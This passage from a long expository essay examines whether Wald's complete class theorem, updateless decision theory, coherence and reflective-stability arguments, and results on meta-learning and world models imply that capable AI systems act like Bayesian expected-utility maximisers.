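| Pay on both | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −100 | 10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | 10,000 | −100 |
| Refuse on both | 0 | 0 |

After seeing the coin, the agent that updates finds that paying costs $100 and doesn't change what it receives on that side. It therefore refuses on both sides. The policy of paying on both sides dominates this one.

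### Choosing a policy by the prior

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. Under UDT, an agent should do what it would have wanted to commit to in advance, so it should pay in the mugging. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) contrasts UDT with the two most popular decision theories, causal and evidential decision theory, under which the agent should refuse.

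Updateless decision theory (UDT) has two versions. An agent using UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, picking the response to its present observation that has the highest expected utility under its original prior. An agent using UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button, then loses its memory of the choice and chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice, and nothing otherwise. Under UDT 1.0, the agent presses red if it thinks its other choice is red with probability above 2/3. It can therefore settle on red both times, although green both times dominates that policy. Under UDT 1.1, it presses green both times. Wald's theorem is about whole policies, so it supports UDT 1.1 rather than UDT 1.0.

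Demski and colleagues also prove that an agent using UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself if its results depend only on its outward behaviour. An agent that updates can prefer to modify itself. If it knew about the mugging before the toss, it would want to bind itself to pay. Nesov suggests it could do this by, for instance, signing a contract to lose $1,000 if it refused.

*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, a 2026 forum post, tries to derive expected utility from stability alone. It objects that the complete class theorem assumes from the start that agents have a utility function. It instead describes a leader who picks a successor to face one of several scenarios, and requires the leader to pick one who would produce the same results as the leader. The leader's choices may depend only on the probability of each outcome under each option.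 A separating hyperplane then yields utilities. The post also assumes that the probabilities of the scenarios do not depend on who the successor is, and that the results in one scenario do not depend on what the successor would do in another. Both assumptions rule out Omega's arrangement, so the theorem does not apply where updating and choosing a policy lead to different actions.

Demski has also written about the drawbacks of choosing by a fixed prior. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Omega asks the agent for another $100 every week because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have paid. An agent that follows UDT pays every week, long after the other outcome has stopped seeming like a real possibility.

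Demski's second example is a prior that gives a 50% chance to Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to update. A UDT agent with this prior will refuse Omega on Earth because of rewards that exist only in Lizard World. An ordinary agent can rule out Lizard World by noticing that it is on Earth, but a UDT agent keeps weighing both worlds.

Demski considers a compromise called eventual learning, in which the agent always uses UDT with a prior updated on its observations up to some earlier time, and that earlier time keeps advancing. The agent pays Omega for a while and then stops. Suppose the arrangement lasts a year and the agent stops after ten weeks. Its gains are (−1,000, 100,000), which lies on the line between refusing and paying every week, (−5,200, 520,000). The policy is admissible, but it is optimal only if tails has probability exactly 1/101. Someone who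 thinks the coin is fair expects $49,500 from it, against $257,400 from paying all year. Demski claims only that UDT can fail to learn in a way that seems bad, not that rationality requires eventual learning.

*Geometric UDT* (2025), also by Demski, applies the complete class theorem directly. In its example, an AI does not know whether people value rainbows or puppies, but it will soon find out. Making rainbows is worth 100 to people who value rainbows, and making puppies is worth 90 to people who value puppies. Suppose people with either set of values also care about what the AI would have made if they had held the other set.

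| Policy | Worth if people value rainbows | Worth if people value puppies |
|---|---|---|
| Always rainbows | 200 | 0 |
| Always puppies | 0 | 180 |
| Whichever people value | 100 | 90 |

With an even prior over whether people value rainbows or puppies, always making rainbows is worth 100 on average and making what people value is worth 95. A UDT agent would therefore make rainbows even after learning that people value puppies. Demski proposes starting from what an updating agent would do and moving to the Nash bargain between the two hypotheses. Here no policy is better under both hypotheses than making what people value, so the AI does that. By the complete class theorem, this policy must be optimal for some prior, and it is optimal if the probability that people value rainbows is 9/19. Demski calls this a "fair prior" and distinguishes it from the AI's "honest prior" of 1/2.

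A commenter thought always making rainbows was the right answer if people care about both worlds equally, since rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski answered that this would be an avoidable catastrophe if people in fact value puppies. Both policies are admissible, so the theorem does not determine which to choose.

### When rules cost something to compute

Demski and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can build a powerful agent the way UDT 1.1 prescribes, by choosing its response to every possible observation in one computation. Even small problems have enormous numbers of rules. If the operator could listen for five separate sounds, there would be 32 possible combinations of sounds and 2³², or about 4.3 billion, deterministic rules for when to repair. Programs 20 bits long can implement at most about a million of them. Wald's theorem compares a rule with every available rule, so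 its result depends on whether those include rules the agent could not run.

Suppose that recognising the noise takes more computation than the operator's controller can manage. The two rules that depend on the noise are then unavailable, leaving always run, always repair and their mixtures. Tossing a fair coin to choose between always run and always repair has risk vector (1, 6). This rule was inadmissible when repair on noise was available, but it is now admissible, and it is optimal among the remaining rules if the probability of a fault is 0.2. Its average risk is then 2, compared with 1.04 for someone with the same prior who could use the noise.

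The coin toss is the best feasible rule for a prior, but it involves no updating. A Bayesian with this prior would raise the probability of a fault to 0.5 after a noise and repair the machine, whereas the controller ignores the noise. Here too, the average loss cannot be minimized separately for each observation, because the controller must do the same thing after either one.

Computation may also be possible but add to the loss. If listening adds a loss of 1 in every state, repair on noise has risk vector (1.4, 4.6). Always repairing with probability 0.7 and always running with probability 0.3 gives (1.4, 4.4), which dominates it. Listening is worthwhile only if the loss it adds is below 0.96, the difference between 2 and 1.04. If the controller cannot randomise, repair on noise with an added loss of 1 is undominated, since always run is worse on a faulty machine and always repair is worse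 on a sound one. But no prior makes it the best of the three, so the theorem fails for this controller.

In 1995, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian called an agent *bounded optimal* if its program has the highest expected performance, over a given distribution of environments, of all the programs its machine can run. Whoever judges the design chooses the distribution, and the program need not contain it or compute with it. In Wald's terms, the programs are the rules, and a program's risk includes the loss from the time and other resources it uses. If there are finitely many states and mixtures of programs are allowed, every undominated program is bounded optimal for some prior.

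Exact Bayesian inference often requires more computation than any computer can do. If a machine has 30 parts, each sound or faulty, there are more than a billion combinations, and each extra part doubles the number. Sometimes the structure of the problem allows a shortcut, but Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks, a standard way of writing down such structure, is NP-hard. A fast method for every case would therefore also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximating the probabilities to a guaranteed accuracy is also NP-hard.

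The usual defence is that the theorem describes an ideal, which real agents should approximate. Steinhardt rejected this in his essay, partly because he had rarely seen it work. He challenged Bayesians to find the few variables that matter among a great many. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the exact problem was probably NP-hard and that he too would try a standard frequentist algorithm for an approximate answer. But he said he could still calculate how probable any proposed solution made the data, and so use Bayesian theory to judge answers he had found by other means.

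This is a reasonable defence of Bayesian theory as a standard for answers, but it does not follow that an agent should imitate Bayesian methods. When listening carries a penalty of 1, a rule that ignores the evidence dominates the rule that uses it as a Bayesian would, so a limited agent can do better by moving further from the ideal procedure.

Demski doubts that the ideal is the right one in any case. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* includes a dialogue with an imaginary Bayesian, who suggests that a limited agent updates only because updating takes less computation than planning for every observation in advance. Demski worries that this still treats UDT as an ideal that limited agents approximate, and asks what prior people should give a powerful AI if they cannot write down their own. The Bayesian says the AI should study people and estimate their prior. An AI that was updateless about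 which estimate was right might act forever on a compromise that is catastrophic by people's real prior, so the Bayesian concedes that it should update on that question. Demski thinks people are in the same position as this AI, because they are still working out which prior to endorse.

Finding the best feasible program also takes computation. To learn that listening is worth at most 0.96, the operator has to compare the risks of several rules. Russell and Subramanian's definition avoids an endless regress because it applies to the program the machine runs, regardless of how anyone chose it.

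## The argument that capable AI must act like a Bayesian

Despite these limits, writers on AI safety have used Wald's theorem to predict how very capable machines will behave. The best-known example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He asks how anyone who has never seen an advanced AI can know that it will reason with probabilities. He answers that many theorems support this conclusion, each proving that if an agent is not defeating its own purposes in some particular way, we can describe it as consistent in some particular way. He gives small examples, but says that "the real argument you're looking for is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem", which he admits he cannot demonstrate simply. He concludes that if we cannot see a sufficiently advanced machine defeating its own purposes, we should by default expect it to look, at least approximately,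 as if it had probabilities and a utility function.

Other writers have used the theorem for other purposes. Demski was looking for the best foundation for decision theory in general in *Complete Class*, while Carlsmith was asking whether people should maximise expected utility. John Wentworth's purpose is closer to Yudkowsky's. In 2021 he proposed a search for "selection theorems", results about which kinds of agent a process such as evolution, training or a market tends to produce. He grants in *Selection Theorems* that results like Wald's do not directly concern selection, but says they prove that another strategy strictly dominates, "and therefore we'd expect that other strategy to be selected, all else equal".

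An older argument is that agents with inconsistent preferences can be exploited, as the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2007. *Coherence theorems*, a page on Arbital, the website for which Yudkowsky wrote his essay, repeats Omohundro's example of someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, and so will spend a lot of money on taxis. The loss builds up over a series of trades that someone has to offer. Wald's theorem doesn't require anyone to offer trades, because it compares whole policies state by state. Demski prefers it for that reason. He sees "no pure consequentialist reason to constrain decisions based on consistency relationships with thought experiments", and he thinks that exploitation arguments rely on hypothetical games with money. With dominance, a critic can point out an agent's mistake by offering it a better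 policy, which helps the agent.

### The argument step by step

The argument from Wald's theorem has four steps:

1. A capable AI will not keep a policy if another available policy dominates it.
2. Every undominated policy is a Bayes rule for some prior.
3. So the AI will act as if it had a prior and a loss function.
4. So we can predict things about it, such as that it will keep the same goals and learn sensibly from evidence.

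Yudkowsky's essay contains the first three steps, with qualifications. The fourth is what someone worried about AI would want to know.

Step 2 is Wald's theorem, with all its conditions. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* argues against the condition that preferences are complete. Wentworth also thinks these theorems have problems, though he complains in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay that most objectors know only the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. His counterexample, in *Some Existing Selection Theorems*, is a financial market. He regards markets as the standard example of a system that no strategy dominates, yet economists know that a market need not behave like any single investor. He explains this by noting that a market's preferences can depend on an internal state that nobody can bet on, such as which traders currently have the most money. He conjectures that undominated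 systems of this kind resemble committees of expected utility maximisers.

Wentworth mentions an exception, a market whose traders all maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. Suppose two such traders have equal wealth and put the probability of rain at 0.8 and 0.4. A ticket that pays 1 if it rains will cost the average, 0.6. Each trader spends a share of his wealth equal to his probability of rain on rain tickets, and the rest on tickets for no rain. If it rains, the first trader's wealth is multiplied by 0.8/0.6 and the second's by 0.4/0.6, leaving them with 2/3 and 1/3 of the total. Bayes' theorem gives the same weights to two hypotheses that started out equally likely and assigned those probabilities to rain.

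### What would remove a dominated policy

Step 1 needs some process that replaces dominated policies, which could be training, competition or the AI's own efforts to improve itself. Wentworth says that the available strategies must be varied enough to include the better one, and that the process must be able to find it.

Training compares policies only on the cases it includes. Always repairing a machine has the risk vector (2, 2), and always scrapping it has (5, 2). If engineers train a controller only on faulty machines, the two policies get the same score, and no amount of training will favour repairing, even though it dominates scrapping. The controller may then scrap sound machines.

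Competition can even remove an undominated policy. Wentworth's example is the *Kelly criterion*, which applies to gamblers who make a long series of independent bets and can stake any part of their wealth on each. Gamblers who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth at each bet have, with probability 1, the highest growth rate in the long run. Suppose that each bet wins with probability 0.6 and pays even money. A gambler who maximises expected wealth stakes everything every time. No other policy has a higher expected wealth, so none dominates hers by her standard, but the chance that she has any money left after ten bets is about 0.6%. A gambler who follows the Kelly criterion stakes a fifth of his wealth each time, and it grows by about 2% per bet in the long run. Both gamblers are Bayesians, but only the second is likely to have money left after many bets. Wentworth points out that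 the criterion predicts which gamblers we will see but gives no reason to want to maximise the logarithm of wealth.

An AI that can modify itself might look for better policies and adopt them, but the search takes computation, and the improvement may not be worth the computation. For example, the rule that dominates the pair of minimax estimates for a coin is better by less than a tenth of a per cent. The AI also has to judge the improvement by its own beliefs. If a new policy does better only in a state that the AI considers impossible, it has no reason to switch.

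Step 1 is therefore most plausible for large losses in situations that come up often. Demski's complaint about hypothetical games applies to the rest, because an agent loses nothing from a policy that does badly only in a state that never occurs. Listing only the states that the AI does meet would avoid this complaint, but Wald's theorem would then not constrain the AI in unfamiliar situations, where a prediction would be most useful. The theorem would give a prior over the listed states, and the AI could do anything after an observation that has probability zero under that prior.

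Yudkowsky anticipates part of this. He grants that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, but replies that if a powerful AI goes in circles only because avoiding them is too hard to compute, people will not notice the circles either, so the machine will look consistent to us. This is probably true, but it also means that our failure to spot circles tells us little about how the machine will behave next, because we can't tell a pointless detour from a purposeful one without knowing the machine's goals.

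### From a description to a prediction

Step 3 is an as-if claim, and Yudkowsky presents it as one. His example is Robert, a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. If Robert accepts every option under $500,000 per life, rejects every option over $600,000, and has no options in between, his choices are equally consistent with a price of $510,000 or $590,000, even if he has never thought of a price.

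Step 4 does not follow from this. If the prior can be anything, almost any behaviour is optimal for some prior, including stabbing oneself with a pencil. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point about utility functions in 2018. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches, so consistency alone does not imply that a system pursues goals in any ordinary sense. Katja Grace replied in 2021 that an agent that notices an inconsistency in its preferences still has a reason to remove it, and she thought that such repairs tend to make agents more goal-directed. In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales concluded that the version of the argument that starts from exploitation fails, although he thought that the way it fails helps us to model advanced AI.

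The first three steps don't establish the two predictions in step 4. They don't imply that an agent's goals last, because an agent that wants one thing on Monday and another on Tuesday can choose an undominated policy each day. The change hurts it only if its actions on the two days interfere, for example if it builds a shed on Monday and pulls it down on Tuesday. The steps also don't imply that an agent learns, because the forecaster who always says 0.3 is Bayesian and never learns.

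To get a prediction, we have to add assumptions about the prior and the loss. Suppose we know the operator's losses from the machine example and that her prior probability of a fault is between 0.1 and 0.4. We can then predict that she will repair on noise. If her losses in the faulty state were ten times as large, the same range of priors would lead her to repair every time.

We can get some of this information from a system's capability. If a system predicts well in some area, its probabilities there must be close to the true frequencies, so its beliefs will resemble those of well-informed people. But we can't infer from its skill at prediction which outcomes it counts as losses.

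Wentworth also lists his "Gooder Regulator Theorem", which is about what goes on inside an agent. A system makes an observation, stores a summary of it, and later uses the summary to do well at some task. Selection favours good results and small summaries. If the later tasks vary enough, the best summary contains exactly the information in the posterior distribution over states. For instance, if a squeal and a rattle are each four times as likely from a faulty machine as from a sound one, the system should store them as the same thing. Unlike Wald's theorem, this gives a reason to expect something like a Bayesian model inside the system. But the theorem assumes a probability distribution over states and observations, so it cannot explain where a prior comes from.

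### Many choices that depend on the same facts

The argument is much stronger when an agent makes many choices that draw on the same resources. Robert has $100 million to spend, and his options include a $1 million liver transplant that saves one life and $100,000 dialysis machines that each save three. If he pays for the transplant and turns down ten of the machines, he saves 29 fewer lives than he could have with the same money. If no rearrangement of his spending would save more lives, his choices fit a single price per life, except for options that cost more than he has left.

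We can replace money and lives with losses in two states. Suppose the operator needs her machine for 100 jobs and will not find out whether it is faulty until they are done. Each repair lasts for one job, and the losses add up. The jobs differ in how much a repair increases her loss if the machine is sound and how much it reduces her loss if the machine is faulty. She has 2¹⁰⁰ plans to choose from, more than 10³⁰.

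If no two jobs have the same ratio of saving to cost, only 101 of these plans are undominated. Suppose the jobs are ranked by this ratio, and a plan includes a repair for one job but not for a higher-ranked one. Moving some probability of repair from the lower job to the higher one can keep her loss the same if the machine is sound and reduce it if the machine is faulty. An undominated plan must therefore include repairs for every job above some point in the ranking and for none below it, and there are 101 such plans.

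Someone who has watched her make these 100 choices knows her exchange rate between the two states to within the gap between two neighbouring jobs, and can predict her next choice unless its ratio falls in that gap. This is the kind of prediction described in step 4, and it requires no assumption about her prior. However, the observer must know the losses for each job, and can infer only the product of her prior and her losses.

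The jobs must also depend on the same facts. If she did them on 100 different machines, each of which might be faulty regardless of the others, all 2¹⁰⁰ plans would be undominated, because she could have a different prior for each machine. How strongly the argument applies to an AI therefore depends on how its choices are linked. An AI that ran a business for a year would make thousands of choices that depended on the same facts, such as whether demand was growing, and it would pay for them all from one budget. Wentworth says the theorems apply most easily to financial markets, and that elsewhere one must think carefully about what counts as a bet. Outside finance there may be nothing that works like money. He hopes that Alex Turner's theorems, according to which most goals call for similar power-seeking actions, could help supply a substitute.

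The size of the loss also matters. In the example of the two jobs, the operator refused a trade at 4 to 1 and then accepted one at 1 to 1. An agent that refused at 4 to 1 and accepted at 3.9 to 1 would lose almost nothing. The linked-choices argument thus supports the prediction that an agent will be roughly consistent in choices that are large, frequent and about the same things.

### Bayes as a law

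Yudkowsky told Steinhardt that he regards Bayesian theory as an account of why methods work. He does not claim that a capable AI will run Bayes' theorem as a procedure. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, a forum post by a critic, calls this a "law" view, in contrast to the view that statistics is a toolbox. On the law view, every good method works because it approximates an ideal Bayesian whose prior summarises everything it knows. The critic says Yudkowsky's favourite comparison is with the Carnot engine, the ideal heat engine that no real engine can beat. Yudkowsky also holds that Einstein could not have been right unless his reasoning had a Bayesian component. If the law view is correct, more capable systems should reach conclusions closer to those of the ideal Bayesian.

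The critic thinks that Wald's theorem is the best argument a Bayesian has, but that it does not show that capable AI must act like a Bayesian. The proof does not require the prior to summarise anyone's knowledge. Statisticians can choose a prior because it gives a method another useful property, such as a small worst-case risk. The critic would first ask an ideal reasoner to approach the truth as data accumulate and to be right as often as it claims, and avoiding dominated methods guarantees neither.

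The critic also doubts that looking for a Bayesian explanation is a good way to find methods. Medical researchers often analyse survival times with David Cox's proportional hazards model. Statisticians later found a Bayesian justification for the model, but it relies on priors so strange that the critic thinks no one would have started from them. A commenter replied that Bayesian theory is a good guide in practice, because a frequentist estimator can be any function of the data, while Bayesian theory leaves a much smaller set to choose from.

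Wald's theorem doesn't require a prior that suits the world, but Yudkowsky's claim does, because it is about *good* methods. If an AI's methods give good results in the actual world, we can expect its conclusions to resemble those of a Bayesian with a well-chosen prior. But that prediction comes from assuming the good results, and the theorem adds little.

### A theorem about choosing a successor

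The April 2026 forum post *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* derives expected utility from stability. Its author objects that a theorem that assumes a utility function, as Wald's does, starts with something that is already an optimiser, and that arguments about exploitation assume the agent wants to keep its money, when it might enjoy trading in circles. The author instead assumes only that agents, given the choice, choose to keep behaving as they do, and expresses this in two axioms.

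The first axiom is *consequentialism*. An agent faces a list of actions, each leading to a lottery (a set of outcomes with known probabilities). Its choice may be random but must depend only on this list. Always taking the first action satisfies the axiom, and so does assigning numbers to outcomes and picking the action whose average number is closest to 12.

The second axiom is *reflective stability*. A leader must appoint a successor, who will face one of several situations with known probabilities. If some candidate would produce the same results as the leader in every situation, the axiom requires the leader to appoint that candidate or another who gives the same overall chance of each outcome.

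The agent that aims for 12 violates the second axiom. Suppose a fair coin decides whether its successor will choose between 12 and 30 or get 0 regardless. The agent itself would choose 12. But appointing a copy of itself gives an average of 6, and appointing a successor that takes 30 gives an average of 15, which is closer to 12. So it appoints a successor that behaves differently from itself.

A well-known pattern in human choices also violates it. Yudkowsky uses an adapted version of an experiment named after the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utilities fit both preferences, because the second pair of gambles is the first pair with a 50% chance of getting to play. Yudkowsky describes how someone with these preferences could lose two cents. A coin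 toss will decide whether she plays, and a switch is set to the certain $1 million. She pays a penny before the toss to switch to the risky gamble. If she wins the toss, she pays another penny to switch back.

This argument works only if she reconsiders after the toss. If she sticks to the risky gamble, she pays one penny and gets what she wanted. The stability axiom applies even if she sticks to the gamble. If she had to appoint someone to play for her after the toss, she would pick someone who would take the risky gamble, although she would take the certain million herself. Wald's theorem gives no argument against these preferences, because it assumes that agents average their losses when the chances are known.

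The general proof treats each lottery as a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of the outcomes. Suppose that the leader chooses P in one situation, where P + d was also available, and Q in another, where Q − d was available. Now consider two appointments:

- A fair coin decides between the two situations. Candidate A copies the leader, for an average of (P + Q)/2. Candidate B takes P in the first situation and Q − d in the second, for an average of (P + Q − d)/2.
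- The second situation now gives Q − d whatever anyone does. Candidate A takes P + d in the first situation, for an average of (P + Q)/2. Candidate B copies the leader, for an average of (P + Q − d)/2.

The leader faces the same list of lotteries in both cases. Stability requires it to choose A in the first and B in the second, but consequentialism requires the same choice in both. So a leader that turns down a move in some direction in one situation never turns down a move in the opposite direction in another.

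The author then shows that the rejected directions form a convex set, which cannot overlap with the set of their opposites. A hyperplane therefore separates the two sets, as in Wald's proof. Its normal vector has one number for each outcome, and these are the utilities, whereas Wald's has one number for each state, and these become the prior. Wald's hyperplane fits one decision problem, so an agent may need a different prior for the next, but here the same utilities fit every situation because the stability axiom links the situations together.

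If several lotteries tie, the author repeats the argument within the hyperplane, which gives a second set of utilities to break the tie, and a third if necessary. Che and colleagues used successive rounds of weights in a similar way. The author also proves the converse, that every agent that maximises utilities in this way is reflectively stable.

A complaint like the one against Wald's theorem applies here. Wald assumes the losses and derives a prior, whereas this theorem assumes the probabilities and derives utilities. It therefore does not show what an agent should believe when it does not know the chances, or how it should learn.

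In the comments, a reader argued that the consequentialism axiom is either trivial or false. If an outcome can include the action, as in "I climbed the mountain and it was sunny", the axiom excludes nothing. If it cannot, people violate the axiom whenever they climb a mountain for its own sake. The author answered that outcomes cannot include actions, because the theorem requires that every action can lead to every outcome, and climbing the mountain cannot lead to not having climbed it. The author suggested treating actions as signals to the muscles and the climb as a consequence, but granted that caring about actions directly is probably not unreasonable and that it breaks the theorem. The reader replied that people can care even about muscle signals, as when someone wants to move their legs after a long flight. An AI that refused to lie whatever the consequences would also care about actions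 directly, so the theorem would not apply to it, however capable it was.

The stability axiom resembles step 1 of the argument from Wald's theorem because it covers every possible appointment, including those the agent will never make. An AI that trains its own replacement is in the leader's position, but only for the candidates and situations it actually faces. The author concedes that people choose successors no more often than they meet someone who wants to exploit their preferences. But the author hopes that something like the theorem applies to thinking, because choosing a plan now is a little like choosing who will act when the next observation arrives. The author says this comparison is imperfect for several reasons, including that a real agent has to work out the lotteries for itself and that thinking can improve its predictions.

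## What training selects for and how trained models behave

Engineers rarely write an AI system's decision rule. They choose a loss and a set of training cases, then adjust the system until its average loss over those cases is low. A Bayes rule minimises an average loss, so training pushes the system towards one without any appeal to dominance. The mix of training cases acts as the prior.

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument about meta-learning, in which a system trains on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tests the argument.

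### How the training data become a prior

Suppose engineers train a controller on a large number of machines, 30% of them faulty. For each machine the controller hears a noise or nothing, repairs or runs the machine, and receives the resulting loss. If π(θ) is the share of training machines in state θ, the average loss of a rule δ is

Σ_θ π(θ) Σₓ P(x | θ) L(θ, δ(x)) = Σ_θ π(θ) R(θ, δ).

The right-hand side is the average risk under the prior π, so the rule that minimises it is by definition a Bayes rule for π. The controller need not apply Bayes' theorem, because the training cases already come in the proportions that the theorem would give. Among the training machines that make a noise, 63% are faulty, so repairing after a noise gives the lower average loss.

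The same holds for a system that predicts sequences. Let q(x) be the probability that it gives to a sequence x, and let the loss be −log q(x). Then the average loss is

Σ_θ π(θ) Σₓ P(x | θ) (−log q(x)) = −Σₓ P(x) log q(x), where P(x) = Σ_θ π(θ) P(x | θ).

Expected log loss is smallest when the predictor's distribution q equals the training distribution P, because any other q adds Σₓ P(x) log(P(x)/q(x)), which is positive. So the best predictor averages the next symbol's probabilities under the different states, weighting each state by its posterior probability. For example, if every bias of a coin is equally common in training, the predictor's probability of heads after h heads in t tosses should be (h + 1)/(t + 2).

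Wald's theorem starts with a rule and then supplies some prior for it. Here an engineer can write down the prior before training and work out what the controller should do, so she would know that training had fallen short if the controller ran noisy machines. A predictor also outputs its probabilities, so she does not have to separate them from its losses.

Ortega and colleagues attach several conditions. The data must come from one of the sources in the training mix. The network must be able to represent the best rule and have enough memory to keep what matters about the past. Training must also reach the minimum, which they call a very strong assumption.

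Even then, the prior suits only the mix of machines seen in training. In a workshop where 3% of machines are faulty, the controller still repairs the noisy ones, although it would do better on average by running every machine, as would the badly calibrated operator.

A Bayes rule can take any action after a signal that never occurred in training, such as a high whine, so the controller's response depends on how its network generalises. Ortega and colleagues make the same point about sequences longer than those in training.

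The choice of training loss also matters. Suppose the engineers train the controller to predict what an expert would do, and the expert knows the state, so she repairs faulty machines and runs sound ones. After a noise, the best prediction is that she repairs with probability 0.63. If the controller acts by drawing at random from its predictions, which statisticians call *Thompson sampling*, it repairs 63% of noisy machines and 10% of quiet ones. Its risk vector under the operator's losses is about (0.41, 5.80), which is dominated by the rule "repair on noise" at (0.4, 3.6). The controller's predictions are the best possible for its training loss, but its actions are inadmissible under the operator's losses. Language models first learn to predict what people wrote, so even one that makes good Bayesian predictions may not make good Bayesian choices.

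Ortega and colleagues also argue that meta-learning can happen without anyone arranging it. A predictor with limited memory that reads one endless stream must return to some memory state again and again. Each stretch between returns then works like a separate training task, whose hidden state is the situation at the start of the stretch. Nobody chooses these tasks or the prior that results from them, and Ortega and colleagues regard the possible side effects as an open problem in AI safety.

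### Tests against the exact solution

Mikulik and colleagues chose 14 tasks for which they could compute the Bayes rule exactly. In ten, a network predicted the next item in a sequence. The other four were *bandit* problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payoffs and must balance trying both against using the better one. For each episode of 20 steps, they drew the hidden quantities from a prior fixed in advance. They trained ten networks per task and compared them with the exact solution on 500 episodes.

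The trained networks behaved almost identically to the Bayes rule. For the bandits, the comparison used rewards earned, because several policies can be optimal. The test is informative because the prior was specified first and the networks could have failed to match it.

The researchers also compared the networks' memories with an ideal predictor's. An ideal predictor of coin tosses needs to remember only the numbers of heads and tails, so it is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads. A second, small network could translate the trained network's memory into these counts and recover nearly the same predictions. Translating the counts back into the trained network's memory was less accurate, probably because the trained network had different memory states for some sequences that the ideal predictor treats as the same.

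Similar memory states are weak evidence unless the outputs also match. In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had memories that resembled the ideal ones by this measure, and Mikulik and colleagues suspect this is because a large random network has a distinct memory state for every history. They also used small networks, with 32 or 256 units per layer, and caution that in harder problems a network may be unable to represent the Bayes rule, or training may not find it.

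### What good performance requires an agent to know

Other theorems show that if an agent performs well enough, its policy must contain accurate information about the world, regardless of how the agent came to perform that way.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes one decision, which does not change the other things that determine its payoff. The utility function is known, and the best decision depends on the state of the world. The agent must do well after any of a large set of changes to the world, and it learns which change has happened. The set includes every change that resets or relabels one variable without regard to the others, and all random mixtures of such changes.

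A controller that gets no signal from the machine illustrates their proof. Suppose that a share p of machines is faulty and that, with probability q, which the controller knows, a supplier swaps in a faulty one. Repairing is best once the probability of a fault, q + (1 − q)p, reaches 0.2. An observer who knows the losses and sees the controller switch from running to repairing at q = 1/9 can calculate that p = 0.1. This is the true share of faulty machines because the controller's choices are the best ones at every q.

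Such changes also separate causes from effects. A machine's noises and faults tend to occur together, but breaking the machine makes a noise more likely, while playing a recording of the noise does not break the machine. A controller that acts well after both kinds of change must treat the two differently.

Richens and Everitt prove that for almost all problems of this kind, an optimal agent's policies determine the whole causal network of variables that influence its utility, including the probabilities. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes how much the utility varies but not its average. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the recovered probabilities are at most proportional to its shortfall, though weak causal links may be lost. They expected the result to extend to agents whose actions change the environment. *A Unifying Perspective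 on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that makes this claim in its title, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the agent's goals instead of the world. The environment has finitely many situations, and the agent always sees which one it is in. The rules do not change, and the agent can get from any situation to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its *depth* is the length of the longest sequence. The agent is competent to depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

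To find out how often a repair works, an observer can give the agent a goal like this: press the left button and then have at most k of the next 100 repairs succeed, or press the right button and have more than k succeed. The agent commits itself with its first press. If repairs work 80% of the time, a good agent switches from right to left when k is about 80, and the observer learns the probability from the switch. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ of any transition probability P satisfies

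|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each attempt takes two sub-goals, reaching the point of trying and getting the stated result, so 100 attempts need a depth of 201. For P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the error is then at most about 0.042.

The theorem yields no result for agents that care only about the next step, and Richens and colleagues prove that this limit is unavoidable. When a one-step agent picks one button over another, its choice shows that the first is at least as likely to work, but both could be nearly useless or nearly perfect.

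In one experiment, agents were trained on longer and longer records of random behaviour in a random environment with 20 situations and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model was still low, and it fell with depth at about the rate the theorem gives.

### Why these theorems have more content

We can infer little about what an agent has learned from a theorem that allows any prior. Richens and colleagues criticize Savage's theorem for this reason. One may be able to fit beliefs and a utility function to a policy that chooses at random, even though choosing at random requires no learning.

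Their theorem is informative because of two restrictions. The agent must always be able to return to earlier states, which rules out Leike and Hutter's threats of permanent ruin. It must also succeed in the actual environment. An operator who always runs her machine is admissible, but she would fail most of the goals in this test.

The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that the agent actually succeeds. Richens and colleagues point out that if the agent is only close to the best *by its own model*, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. So the theorem connects competence with knowledge, and an agent that is consistent but wrong satisfies only the weaker condition of doing well by its own model. They prove that the agent's policy determines a model of the world, but not that the agent consults one when it plans.

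Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows agents that act partly at random and cannot see everything, and requires competence at far fewer goals. For agents that randomise, the theorem requires δ below one half. This condition makes sense because an agent that picks its first button by tossing a fair coin achieves at least half the best possible chance on every either-or goal of this kind, and its choices reveal nothing.

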